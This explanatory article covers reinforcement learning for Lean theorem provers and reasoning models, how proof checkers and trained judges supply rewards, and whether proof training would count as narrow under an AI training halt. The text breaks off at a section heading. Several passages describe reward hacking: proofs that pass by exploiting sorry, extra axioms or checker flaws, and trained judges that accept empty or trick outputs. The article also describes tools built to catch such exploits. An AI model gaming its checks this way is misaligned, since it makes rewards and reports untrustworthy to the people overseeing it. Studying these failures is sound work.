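# Reinforcement Learning for Formal Theorem Proving: What Transfers to General Reasoning Models, and Whether It Counts as Narrow Training

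## Formal proof, reinforcement learning and training halts: the background

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians and computer scientists have done this by hand for decades. Neural networks have done it too since about 2020, and the best known of them learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a proof, a program accepts or rejects it, and training makes successful approaches more likely next time. Companies now train general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, in much the same way, with other automatic checks alongside or in place of the proof checker. This overlap raises the technical question of how much of what works in provers also works in general models. A policy question depends on the answer, namely whether an agreement between governments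 to stop the training of powerful AI would cover a system trained only on mathematics.

### A proof that a computer can check

Most recent provers write in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its whole proof:

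```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro ⟨hp, hq⟩
  exact ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The letters `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, `∧` means "and", the arrow means "implies", and `by` announces that a proof made of tactics follows. A tactic is a command that advances the proof by one step, and this proof has two of them. Before the first, Lean displays the following:

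```
p q : Prop
⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

This display is the proof state. It lists what the proof may assume and, after the symbol `⊢`, the goal that remains. The tactic `intro` assumes the left side of the implication, and the angle brackets split that assumption into its two halves, with the names `hp` and `hq`:

```
p q : Prop
hp : p
hq : q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The tactic `exact` then offers an expression that should fill the goal exactly, here the same two halves in the opposite order. No goal remains, so the proof is complete. If the last line had been `exact ⟨hp, hq⟩`, Lean would have returned an error, because that pair proves `p ∧ q` and the goal is `q ∧ p`. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook, recommends `exact` partly because its failure shows that something has gone wrong. Other tactics do more in one step. Some run an automated procedure, and some break a goal into several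 subgoals, each of which needs its own proof, so a long proof has the shape of a tree.

Tactics are instructions for building a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument. (For the theorem above, the term is a function that takes a pair and returns it swapped.) The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, does nothing except check these terms. The Lean reference manual therefore says that a bug in a tactic cannot threaten the soundness of the system, since the kernel must still check the tactic's output. This also makes Lean convenient for machine learning, because the tactics can come from any source, even a network that is wrong 99 times in 100, and any term the kernel accepts is still a proof.

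A formal proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the statement somebody had in mind. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, stresses that the kernel checks whether a particular formal statement follows within a given logic and library, not whether that statement captures the intended problem. A translator who turns "for every positive number" into "for some positive number" may end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The danger is greatest in autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, which prover developers rely on because so little mathematics exists in formal form.

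Most of what does exist is in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors as of August 2026. To prove a serious theorem, people import what they need from the library, state the new result using its definitions, and cite its theorems rather than work up from the axioms. Mathlib also provides neural provers with worked examples by human experts.

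### How a model learns to prove

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of words or symbols) and learns to predict the next one. From enough text, it learns a good deal of grammar, many facts and common patterns of argument. The model at the end of pretraining is called a base model. Google DeepMind pretrained the network in its prover AlphaProof, which has 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, which introduced OpenAI's prover GPT-f, found that pretraining on mathematical material produced a better prover than pretraining on generic web pages.

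The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. For a prover, an example is a proof state together with the tactic that a human used there. The theorem above would supply two examples, the first state with its `intro` and the second with its `exact`. Hubert and colleagues extracted about 300,000 such pairs from Mathlib. After this training, the network can write plausible Lean and has some ability to predict the next tactic. But it has learned only from existing human proofs, and there are not many of these by the standards of machine learning.

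Reinforcement learning lets the model go beyond its examples by generating its own. The part of the model that proposes the next action is called the policy. Given a proof state, it assigns a probability to each possible tactic. One complete attempt at a problem is a rollout, and the reward is a number that scores it. If a prover makes eight attempts at `and_swap`, and five end in an error while three reach a state with no goals, training adjusts the parameters so that the tactics in the three successful attempts become more probable in similar states. The prover then moves on to other problems, perhaps millions of them. Many provers also learn a value estimate, which predicts how much work remains from a given point, so that a search program can focus on branches that look nearly finished. AlphaProof has both a policy and a value estimate, and loses one point for every tactic it applies,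 which favours short proofs. For the hardest problems, it adds test-time reinforcement learning, which is further training on variants of the problem it is trying to solve.

A verifiable reward is a score that comes from an automatic check. The check can be the kernel, a unit test for code, or a comparison with the known answer to a sum. With checks like these, developers can run the same loop on a model that writes ordinary prose. The rollout is then written reasoning followed by an answer, and the check covers only the answer. This check is weaker than the kernel's because bad reasoning can still reach the right answer, whereas a Lean proof with one bad step fails.

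Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A rule of thumb for pretraining allows six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Reinforcement learning is harder to tally because the rollouts also use computation. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a prover that tries a thousand tactics for each one it learns from will use most of its computation on those attempts. A FLOP total measures how much computation went into a model but not what it was for, so a quadrillion operations used on Lean count the same as a quadrillion used on company emails.

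### From GPT-f to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2020 GPT-f proved 56% of a held-out set of theorems in Metamath, an older and simpler formal language than Lean; the best earlier system had proved 21%. The maintainers of Metamath's main library also accepted some of its proofs, which were shorter than the existing ones. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) borrowed from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, and used a network to guide a search through possible proofs. Search alone brought the score on a comparable Metamath test to 65%, and training on the prover's own attempts at the test theorems, without their human proofs, raised it to 83%. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system with its own geometry language, together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the level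 of a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems for them, and the systems used days of computation, more time than contestants get. The following year verifiable rewards became a standard way to train general-purpose models to reason, with DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the best-known open example. General-purpose models were then applied to formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, fully formulated in Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later.

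So in six years, models trained on broad data for many kinds of task overtook specialist provers, which developers train mainly or only to produce formal proofs. Anyone who wants to regulate the two kinds separately needs to know how they are related.

### Training halts, and why they need a line

A training halt is an agreement or law that stops the training of AI models beyond a stated limit. Its advocates fear that continued progress will produce a superintelligence that nobody can control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long held this view, published a detailed draft in November 2025, written as a treaty between the United States and China that other countries would later join. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The pretraining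 run in the example above, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, would be allowed but monitored. Computation is attractive to limit because it needs specialised chips, which a handful of factories make and inspectors can count, while software is much harder to monitor.

A limit based only on the size of a training run would block very large models of the weather or protein structure, which few people regard as steps towards superintelligence. A halt that blocks such models will have trouble finding and keeping signatories, so drafters add carve-outs, which exempt a stated class of systems. MIRI leaves room for narrow applications and mentions medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. A size limit would also allow a small run that uses a much better algorithm, which is why MIRI would restrict certain research as well as training.

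Once a treaty contains the word "narrow", inspectors need a test for applying it. They could look at the training data, the developer's stated purpose, or what the finished model can do, and these criteria can lead to different conclusions.

Mathematics is hard to classify under any such test. A specialist prover takes in a proof state and outputs a tactic, so it looks about as narrow as a chess program, but Polu and Sutskever chose theorem proving because, in their words, "an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly". This was a hope, stated in 2020 as a reason for doing the research, and it takes experiments to find out whether it holds. If it does, exempting mathematics from a halt would permit the progress the halt is meant to prevent. If it doesn't, banning provers would give up a useful scientific instrument for very little gain in safety. Even the phrase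 "trained only on mathematics" is loose, since AlphaProof's pretraining included a lot of code.

### Three meanings of transfer

Such experiments need a sharper question than whether proof training "transfers", because the word covers three different things.

One kind of transfer is recipe transfer, in which a team takes a technique that worked in theorem proving, such as a kind of reward, a way of generating problems or a search procedure, and applies it in a different kind of model. AlphaProof itself came from an earlier recipe transfer, in which Hubert and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's training loop from board games to Lean. No knowledge of Go was carried over, and the network learned from code, mathematical text and its own proofs.

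Skill transfer concerns the trained model itself, and whether training it only on mathematics makes it better at anything else. To measure this, you test the model on other tasks, such as writing programs or answering questions about law, both before and after the mathematical training. The first test is essential because a model that can discuss contract law after a month of training on Lean most likely learned to do so in pretraining, and only the difference between the two results can be attributed to the Lean training.

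Finally, a specialist's outputs could become training data for another model, which is a form of distillation. A general-purpose model could learn from the specialist's checked proofs even if the specialist could do nothing except write proofs. General-purpose models can also help train specialists. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate AlphaProof's practice problems into Lean.

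One kind of transfer can occur without the others. A training recipe might carry over to general models almost unchanged while the prover it came from remains useless outside Lean, and a prover whose skills don't transfer at all might still be an excellent source of training data. Each kind raises a different concern for a halt. If skills transfer, the concern is the prover's own parameters, and an inspector would have to test the model on tasks its developers never intended. If the recipe transfers, the concern is published papers and engineers' knowledge, which a cap on training runs does not restrict. With distillation, the concern is a file of proofs, which somebody could copy out of an exempt facility onto an ordinary disk.

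## The proof checker as the source of reward

The parts of a training recipe can transfer separately, but the reward is the one the others depend on. Without it, there is no way to determine when a search has finished or which attempts training should reinforce. In a prover, the reward comes from Lean, which takes little compute to run and is very hard to exploit. How much of the recipe transfers to other kinds of work depends first on whether they have a comparable check.

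### Proving as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a task with states, actions and a rule for what each action leads to. Hubert and colleagues put Lean into this form for AlphaProof. The state is Lean's proof state, which the network reads as text. An action is one tactic, also written as text, so the number of possible actions is unlimited, whereas a Go program chooses among at most 361 points on the board. If Lean runs the tactic successfully, the resulting proof state becomes the next state. If the tactic fails, the environment discards it. An episode begins with a statement to prove and ends when Lean has verified a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

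A tactic counts as working only if it runs without an error and builds a piece of proof that fits the goal and does not contain `sorry`, the word Lean users write where a proof is still missing. Each tactic also has a time limit, and the environment caps the size of whole numbers, because a single tactic could otherwise start a calculation too long to finish. The environment can also replace a goal with its negation, so AlphaProof can learn from refuting false statements as well as from proving true ones.

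The reward is −1 for every tactic, with no bonus for finishing the proof. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so a state two tactics away from a finished proof has a return of −2. This makes the value estimate easy to interpret, since it predicts how many tactics remain.

When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, you might expect the return to add up the costs of all the branches. AlphaProof uses the minimum instead, which means that only the longest branch counts. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into a branch that needs 3 tactics and a branch that needs 5. The return is −1 for the split and −5 for the longer branch, −6 in total, where summing would give −9. The difference matters when the prover compares ways of splitting the same goal:

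| Tactics needed in the two branches | Return with the minimum | Return with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | −5 | −9 |
| 3 and 5 | −6 | −9 |
| 1 and 7 | −8 | −9 |

All three proofs use nine tactics, so the sum gives them the same return. The minimum favours the even split, and Hubert and colleagues say they use it because it encourages subgoals of balanced difficulty. That seems sensible for a prover that has to search, because a split that leaves one branch almost as long as the original problem has made little progress. However, the minimum does not penalise every wasted tactic. In the 3-and-5 proof, the shorter branch could grow to 5 tactics without changing the return.

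### Rewarding whole proofs or single steps

Most open provers use a simpler setup. The model writes a whole proof as one piece of text, Lean tries to compile it, and the reward depends on whether the proof compiles. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with a small bonus for correct formatting. Mistral AI trained *Leanstral 1.5*, an open prover from July 2026, partly in a similar setting, where the model submits a proof, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again until the proof compiles or the budget runs out.

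A pass-or-fail reward discards a lot of information. A proof with nineteen good tactics and one bad one scores the same as gibberish. Worse, the usual training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that groups in which every attempt fails are common even when the checker is perfect.

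Lean can supply more, since it reports which tactic failed. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turned these reports into a reward for each tactic. In a proof that passes, every tactic scores 1. In a proof that fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. So if the third of five tactics fails, the scores are −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The last two tactics may contain no errors themselves, but the model wrote them after the proof had already failed.

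Kim and Yun then subtract the success rate on that problem, which penalizes failure more heavily on easy problems. They assign the result to the first token of each tactic, usually its name (such as `intro` or `apply`), because that word largely determines what the tactic will do. Finally, they add the ordinary pass-or-fail signal for the whole proof.

The gain was modest. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter prover solved 56.7% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean, with 64 attempts per problem. Step rewards alone raised that by 0.1 points, pass-or-fail rewards by 1.2, and the combined reward by 2.5. Across two provers, two benchmarks and two numbers of attempts, the combined reward beat pass-or-fail by between 0 and 1.4 points, while results varied by up to about a point between runs.

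Ji and colleagues gained less from a different design, which gave successful proofs extra credit for using few tactics, using powerful ones, or closing many goals per step. The bonus for using few tactics raised their miniF2F score from 68.4% to 69.2%, about two problems out of 244, and the other two bonuses lowered it. Showing the model Lean's error messages as text helped more. With the same pass-or-fail reward, a prover that could read the errors and revise its proof scored 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for one that could not.

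Step rewards probably add so little because Lean can check whether a step is legal but not whether it is useful. A prover can rewrite a goal back and forth indefinitely without an error and get no closer to a proof. Most of the gain from training comes from the pass-or-fail check on the finished proof. This should make the recipe easier to transfer, because few other fields could reliably check each step.

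### What an accepted proof leaves open

Besides misstating the intended theorem, a formal statement can be defective in itself. This one has a contradiction in its assumptions:

```
theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n * n = 7 := by
  omega
```

A theorem that assumes a number is both below 3 and above 5 is vacuously true, because no such number exists. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and Lean accepts the proof. A prover trained on many such statements earns rewards for spotting contradictory assumptions. Benchmarks contain defective statements too. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite examined five benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which it confirmed mechanically. Some of the defects made problems trivial, and others made them impossible.

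Lean can also accept a proof that is incomplete or rests on a false assumption. It gives only a warning when a file contains `sorry` in place of a proof. A file can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean assumes without proof, and declaring that 1 = 2 makes it possible to prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor's blue tick marks, which mark a theorem as proved, appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. A separate command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and it lists `sorry` as an axiom too.

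How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. If the author is honest but makes mistakes, the tick marks and the list of axioms are normally enough. The manual reserves its strictest procedure for malicious proofs, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. They belong there regardless of the model's motives, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward, and a trick that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a valid proof.

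AlphaProof's environment lets it work on one subgoal at a time by closing all the others with a private axiom that can prove anything. Because this axiom could let an invalid proof pass, Hubert and colleagues check each finished proof separately. They write the complete theorem and its proof to a new file, run the standard Lean program on it, and confirm that the proof relies only on Lean's three built-in axioms, which mathematicians commonly accept.

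Other developers can get similar protection from SafeVerify, a public tool. According to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, it compares two compiled files, one with the statements to prove and one with the submitted proofs. It confirms that each theorem still has the same name and statement, rechecks everything in the submission with the kernel, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. It also rejects proofs that rely on running compiled code, even though some of them are correct. It does not protect against code that attacks the computer's files during compilation, so its developers suggest compiling in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Lean's own tool for high-risk cases, comparator, includes a sandbox and, according to Reservoir, can run a second kernel alongside the official one.

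In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions, one user lists AI-written solutions that compiled without a `sorry` but failed SafeVerify. Mistral AI uses its own version of SafeVerify to judge Leanstral's work in a second training setting, where the model edits files and runs commands as a programmer would, which gives it more ways to interfere with a check. None of these tools checks whether the theorem's statement expresses the intended claim, so a person still has to read it.

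### Checks for other kinds of work

Program verification is the task closest to theorem proving, since the same kernel can check a proof that a program meets a formal specification. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral, which does this kind of work, found five previously unknown bugs across 57 open-source code repositories. The kernel can't check whether the specification describes what the program's users want, just as it can't check whether a formal theorem statement matches the intended one.

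Most programs have no formal specification, only tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Developers of general-purpose models use tests heavily as rewards, but tests tend to accept some incorrect programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker searched for incorrect repairs to real software that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

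Checking against a known final answer is even easier, and it mostly errs in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. When a rule-based checker accepts a mathematical answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but it rejects 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation. For example, a program that compares text will mark "0.5" wrong if the answer key has "1/2". On general science questions, such checkers reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. The more basic limitation is that the check covers only the last line. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and readily declared other invalid proofs correct. A proof task may also have no final answer to compare.

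Lean can also provide rewards for problems in ordinary language. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a model answers a question many times, a translator turns the most common answer into a Lean statement, and the answer earns a reward only if a prover can prove the statement. For three models, this reward worked about as well as training on the true answers. One averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with the true answers. But the translation step brings back errors that the kernel had removed, and the answers the pipeline approved were right 84.5% of the time.

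### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the trained judge

For a proof written in ordinary prose, the remaining option is to train a second model to judge it. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a detailed published example. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate solutions, and paid mathematicians to grade a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

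The judge, which Shao and colleagues call the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, provided that the answer has the right format. But a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 gets the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. So they trained another model, the meta-verifier, to grade whether the listed faults are real and justify the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's fault-finding rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

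The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator. The generator writes a proof and also a critique of its own proof, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the critique),

where the accuracy is again 1 minus the distance between two scores, here the generator's own and the verifier's. If the proof is worthless and the critique admits as much for the right reasons, the generator gets 0.24. If the critique calls the same proof perfect, it gets 0. A correct proof with an accurate critique gets the full 1. It therefore pays to find and repair faults before submitting, and to admit the ones that remain.

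As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new graded examples. Shao and colleagues automated this grading too. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every complaint. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no complaints, the proof got a 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic process replaced human grading entirely.

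DeepSeekMath-V2 solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results are better evidence than the paper's comparison with rival models on 91 easier problems, which the model's own verifier graded. The results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 candidate proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews.

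Studies from 2026 suggest that judging proofs is still hard for models without such special training. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on American olympiad proofs with deliberately inserted errors and found that they fell short of expert-level agreement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs. Standard model judges repeatedly accepted invalid proofs, while a checker that examined every step caught all 10 of them but also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these three, it objected to an assumption that human experts leave unstated. Catching all 10 is encouraging, but a checker that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

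### When correct attempts are rare

That uncertainty matters because reinforcement learning on hard problems produces mostly failures. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts and 0.1% of them are right. A judge that accepts every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 100 right attempts and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the attempts it accepts are right. On easier problems, where half the attempts are right, that figure would be about 99% for the same judge. For even 90% of the accepted attempts on the hard problems to be right, the judge could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong attempts.

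A fully independent second review would cut the 999 bad attempts to about 10, but models tend to miss the same things. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine frontier judges together carried about as much information as two independent ones. The 64 reviews in DeepSeekMath-V2 come from a single model, so a proof that exploits one of that model's blind spots could pass all of them.

Whether the wrong 91% ruins training depends on what those attempts have in common. If the judge's errors are random, the wrong attempts it accepts have no more in common than the ones it rejects, so training has no particular mistake to reinforce. Models can learn despite a lot of this noise. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

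Errors that the model can learn to trigger can do more harm. When researchers rigged a checker to accept any answer containing the word "python", final accuracy on a set of arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. In another case, an ordinary language-model judge accepted openings with no content, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained against it became the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate, though they warn that 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used models from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen.

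Lean has loopholes too, but a developer who finds one can usually close it permanently by banning an axiom or comparing the statements. Trained judges are harder to repair. When one group retrained its judges to resist known tricks, a new search found others that worked 9% to 31% of the time. Step rewards have the same problem outside Lean, because a trained model has to score the steps. In one study, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from such a scorer.

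Developers can therefore easily use the pass-or-fail reward to train general-purpose models, and they already do so on a large scale. The reward is less reliable outside theorem proving, though the difference is small for verified software, and tests and answer keys are reliable enough for useful training in coding and calculation. For a legal argument or a research plan, the developer has to build a judge, retrain it as the model improves, and keep checking by other means that high scores still go to good work.

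## Where the training problems come from

A prover needs statements to attempt during training, and it works through them quickly. A program learning Go doesn't run out of material, because its own moves from the empty board lead to millions of new positions. The games also get harder as it improves, because it plays against a copy of itself. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play could reach everything else. A person or a program therefore has to supply each statement.

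Letting two provers compete doesn't solve this. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) describes a hypothetical contest over a fixed list of 100 theorems from an existing library plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The provers would improve until they could prove the 100 theorems and then stall, because no small improvement would let them prove Goldbach's conjecture.

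Fixed lists of statements cause the same trouble in practice. Many open provers learn by expert iteration, in which the prover attempts every statement on a list, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and tries again. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU days to do this with Lean-workbook, a large public collection of statements. But Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that the gains soon level off, because the prover finds hardly any correct proofs for the statements that remain.

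### Translating a million problems

AlphaProof gets most of its statements through autoformalization. To build the translator, its developers started with about 2,500 problems, from pre-algebra to Olympiad level, that experts had translated into Lean by hand. For about 50 of these, the experts also explained the translation step by step. Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated those explanations to write new ones for the other problems, which gave about 7,000 training examples, each with a problem, an explanation and a Lean statement. The developers then fine-tuned a Gemini model on these examples.

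To improve the translator, they had it translate problems for which they already had an expert's version. A version of AlphaProof with limited computing power then tried to prove that the two statements were equivalent, since comparing the text would miss equivalent statements such as `Even n` and `n % 2 = 0`. Whenever it succeeded, they added the new translation and its explanation to the training data for the next round. This eventually produced about 70,000 examples.

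The equivalence test can approve a bad translation, because any two true statements are equivalent in Lean's logic and a strong enough prover could prove each one separately. The small budget reduces this risk. On a hard problem, a weak prover will rarely prove both statements separately, so it will mostly succeed when they are close restatements of each other.

Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator's first answer was correct for 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems, according to a panel of Lean experts. (Each "first answer" was already the product of a vote among drafts and some quick automatic checks.) The success rate varied a lot by subject, and so did AlphaProof's own success on a larger set of past Olympiad problems that experts had translated:

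| Subject | Correct translations, first answer | Problems AlphaProof proved, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof may be weak at combinatorics because it practised on poor translations, but combinatorics is also hard for people to formalize. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems from 2024, and the experts spent the whole first day unable to formalize one of them. The figures don't show how much of the weakness comes from a shortage of good practice problems and how much from the difficulty of the subject.

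The translator produced about 80 million Lean statements from about 1 million problems. The developers got this many by sampling many different translations of each problem and by running the whole collection through again whenever the translator improved. Lean can only check a definite claim, so for problems of the form "find all *n* such that ...", they collected plausible answers and inserted them. They also removed source documents that closely resembled the test problems. The translation took slightly more computing than the reinforcement learning that followed.

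### Proving a bad translation wrong

With a first-answer success rate of 60% on Olympiad problems, many of the 80 million statements must be wrong. Suppose the original problem is to show that a − b + b = a for all integers, and the translator writes "natural numbers" instead:

```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and 0 − 1 + 1 is 1. The statement is false, and a prover can show this:

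```
example : ¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a := by
  intro h
  have h₁ := h 0 1
  omega
```

The first tactic assumes the claim for all natural numbers, the second applies it to 0 and 1, and `omega` finds the contradiction. The kernel checks this refutation as strictly as it checks any proof, so the network learns something correct about subtraction even though nobody intended to pose this problem.

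AlphaProof can therefore train without identifying which translations are faithful. For each attempt, it randomly selects whether to prove or disprove the statement, with equal probability. One drawback is that about half of all attempts cannot succeed. Another is that some unfaithful translations are trivial, like the theorem with contradictory assumptions in the previous section, and contribute very little to training.

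Accuracy matters much more when the statement is the one you want to prove. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof worked from the experts' translations. The developers also tried the automatic translator as a side experiment, and it correctly translated three problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

### Choosing what to attempt next

Attempting 80 million statements equally often would waste most of the computing. A scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, keeps a record of recent attempts at each statement and gives it a priority. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists the settings:

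| Record so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 attempts, or a mixture of successes and failures | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

If the pool held equal numbers of the first three kinds, and the scheduler chose in proportion to priority, about 91% of attempts would go to new or sometimes-solved statements, 9% to unsolved ones and 0.1% to mastered ones. Sometimes-solved statements get high priority because they supply correct proofs that the network doesn't yet produce reliably. The prover has little left to learn from statements it always proves, and it has no proofs to learn from for statements it never proves.

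AlphaProof also searches more on statements it hasn't solved. The first attempt has a budget of 250 simulations (single expansions of the search tree), and each recent failure multiplies that by 1.17. The budget is about 880 after 8 failures and reaches its cap of 16,000 after 27. During training, the share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove fell steadily to only a fraction of the collection.

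The scheduler needs only a count of successes and failures, so developers could also use it for programming exercises or logic puzzles, as long as they can trust the count.

### AlphaGeometry's random figures

Hubert and colleagues left Olympiad geometry out of AlphaProof because Mathlib then lacked much of the necessary vocabulary, such as incircles. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which works in its own small language instead. Its training problems all come from a program, not people. The program draws random figures and works out which theorems hold in them.

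The program relies on a symbolic engine, which is software with no neural network. The engine starts from the known facts about a figure and applies fixed geometric rules, along with algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until nothing new follows. It is fast, but it can only derive facts about points already in the figure. Many Olympiad problems need an extra point, called an auxiliary point, and there are infinitely many places to put it.

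A small example shows how the program makes a lesson about auxiliary points without knowing in advance which points are useful:

1. It draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, marks the midpoint D of BC, and puts a point E somewhere on the line AC.
2. The engine derives everything it can. Since D is the midpoint, BD = DC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. It follows that the angles at B and C are equal, and that AD is perpendicular to BC.
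3. The program picks one of these facts, say that the angles at B and C are equal, and traces back through its derivation. The derivation used AB = AC and the midpoint D. It never used E, so the program drops E.
4. The chosen fact concerns only A, B and C, and anyone could draw those three points without D. The program therefore moves D out of the problem and into the proof.

The resulting problem is "In triangle ABC, AB = AC. Prove that the angles at B and C are equal", and its solution begins "Let D be the midpoint of BC". If the program had picked the other fact, that AD is perpendicular to BC, D would have stayed in the problem because it is part of that fact, and the theorem would have provided training only in deduction.

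A language model trained on such examples learns to suggest points to add. On a new problem, the engine first runs alone. If it doesn't reach the goal, the model adds a point and the engine runs again, repeating until the engine finds a proof or time runs out.

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of starting conditions and ran the process on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary points. They trained a language model with 151 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of AlphaProof's network, first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. On 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 onwards, none of which appeared in the training data, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25. When the model was trained on a fifth of the data, the full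 system solved 21.

AlphaGeometry's model learns by imitating proofs that its symbolic engine has already found, without the reinforcement learning that AlphaProof uses. Each training theorem comes with its proof, so AlphaGeometry avoids the shortage of proofs that limits other provers.

### The larger second version

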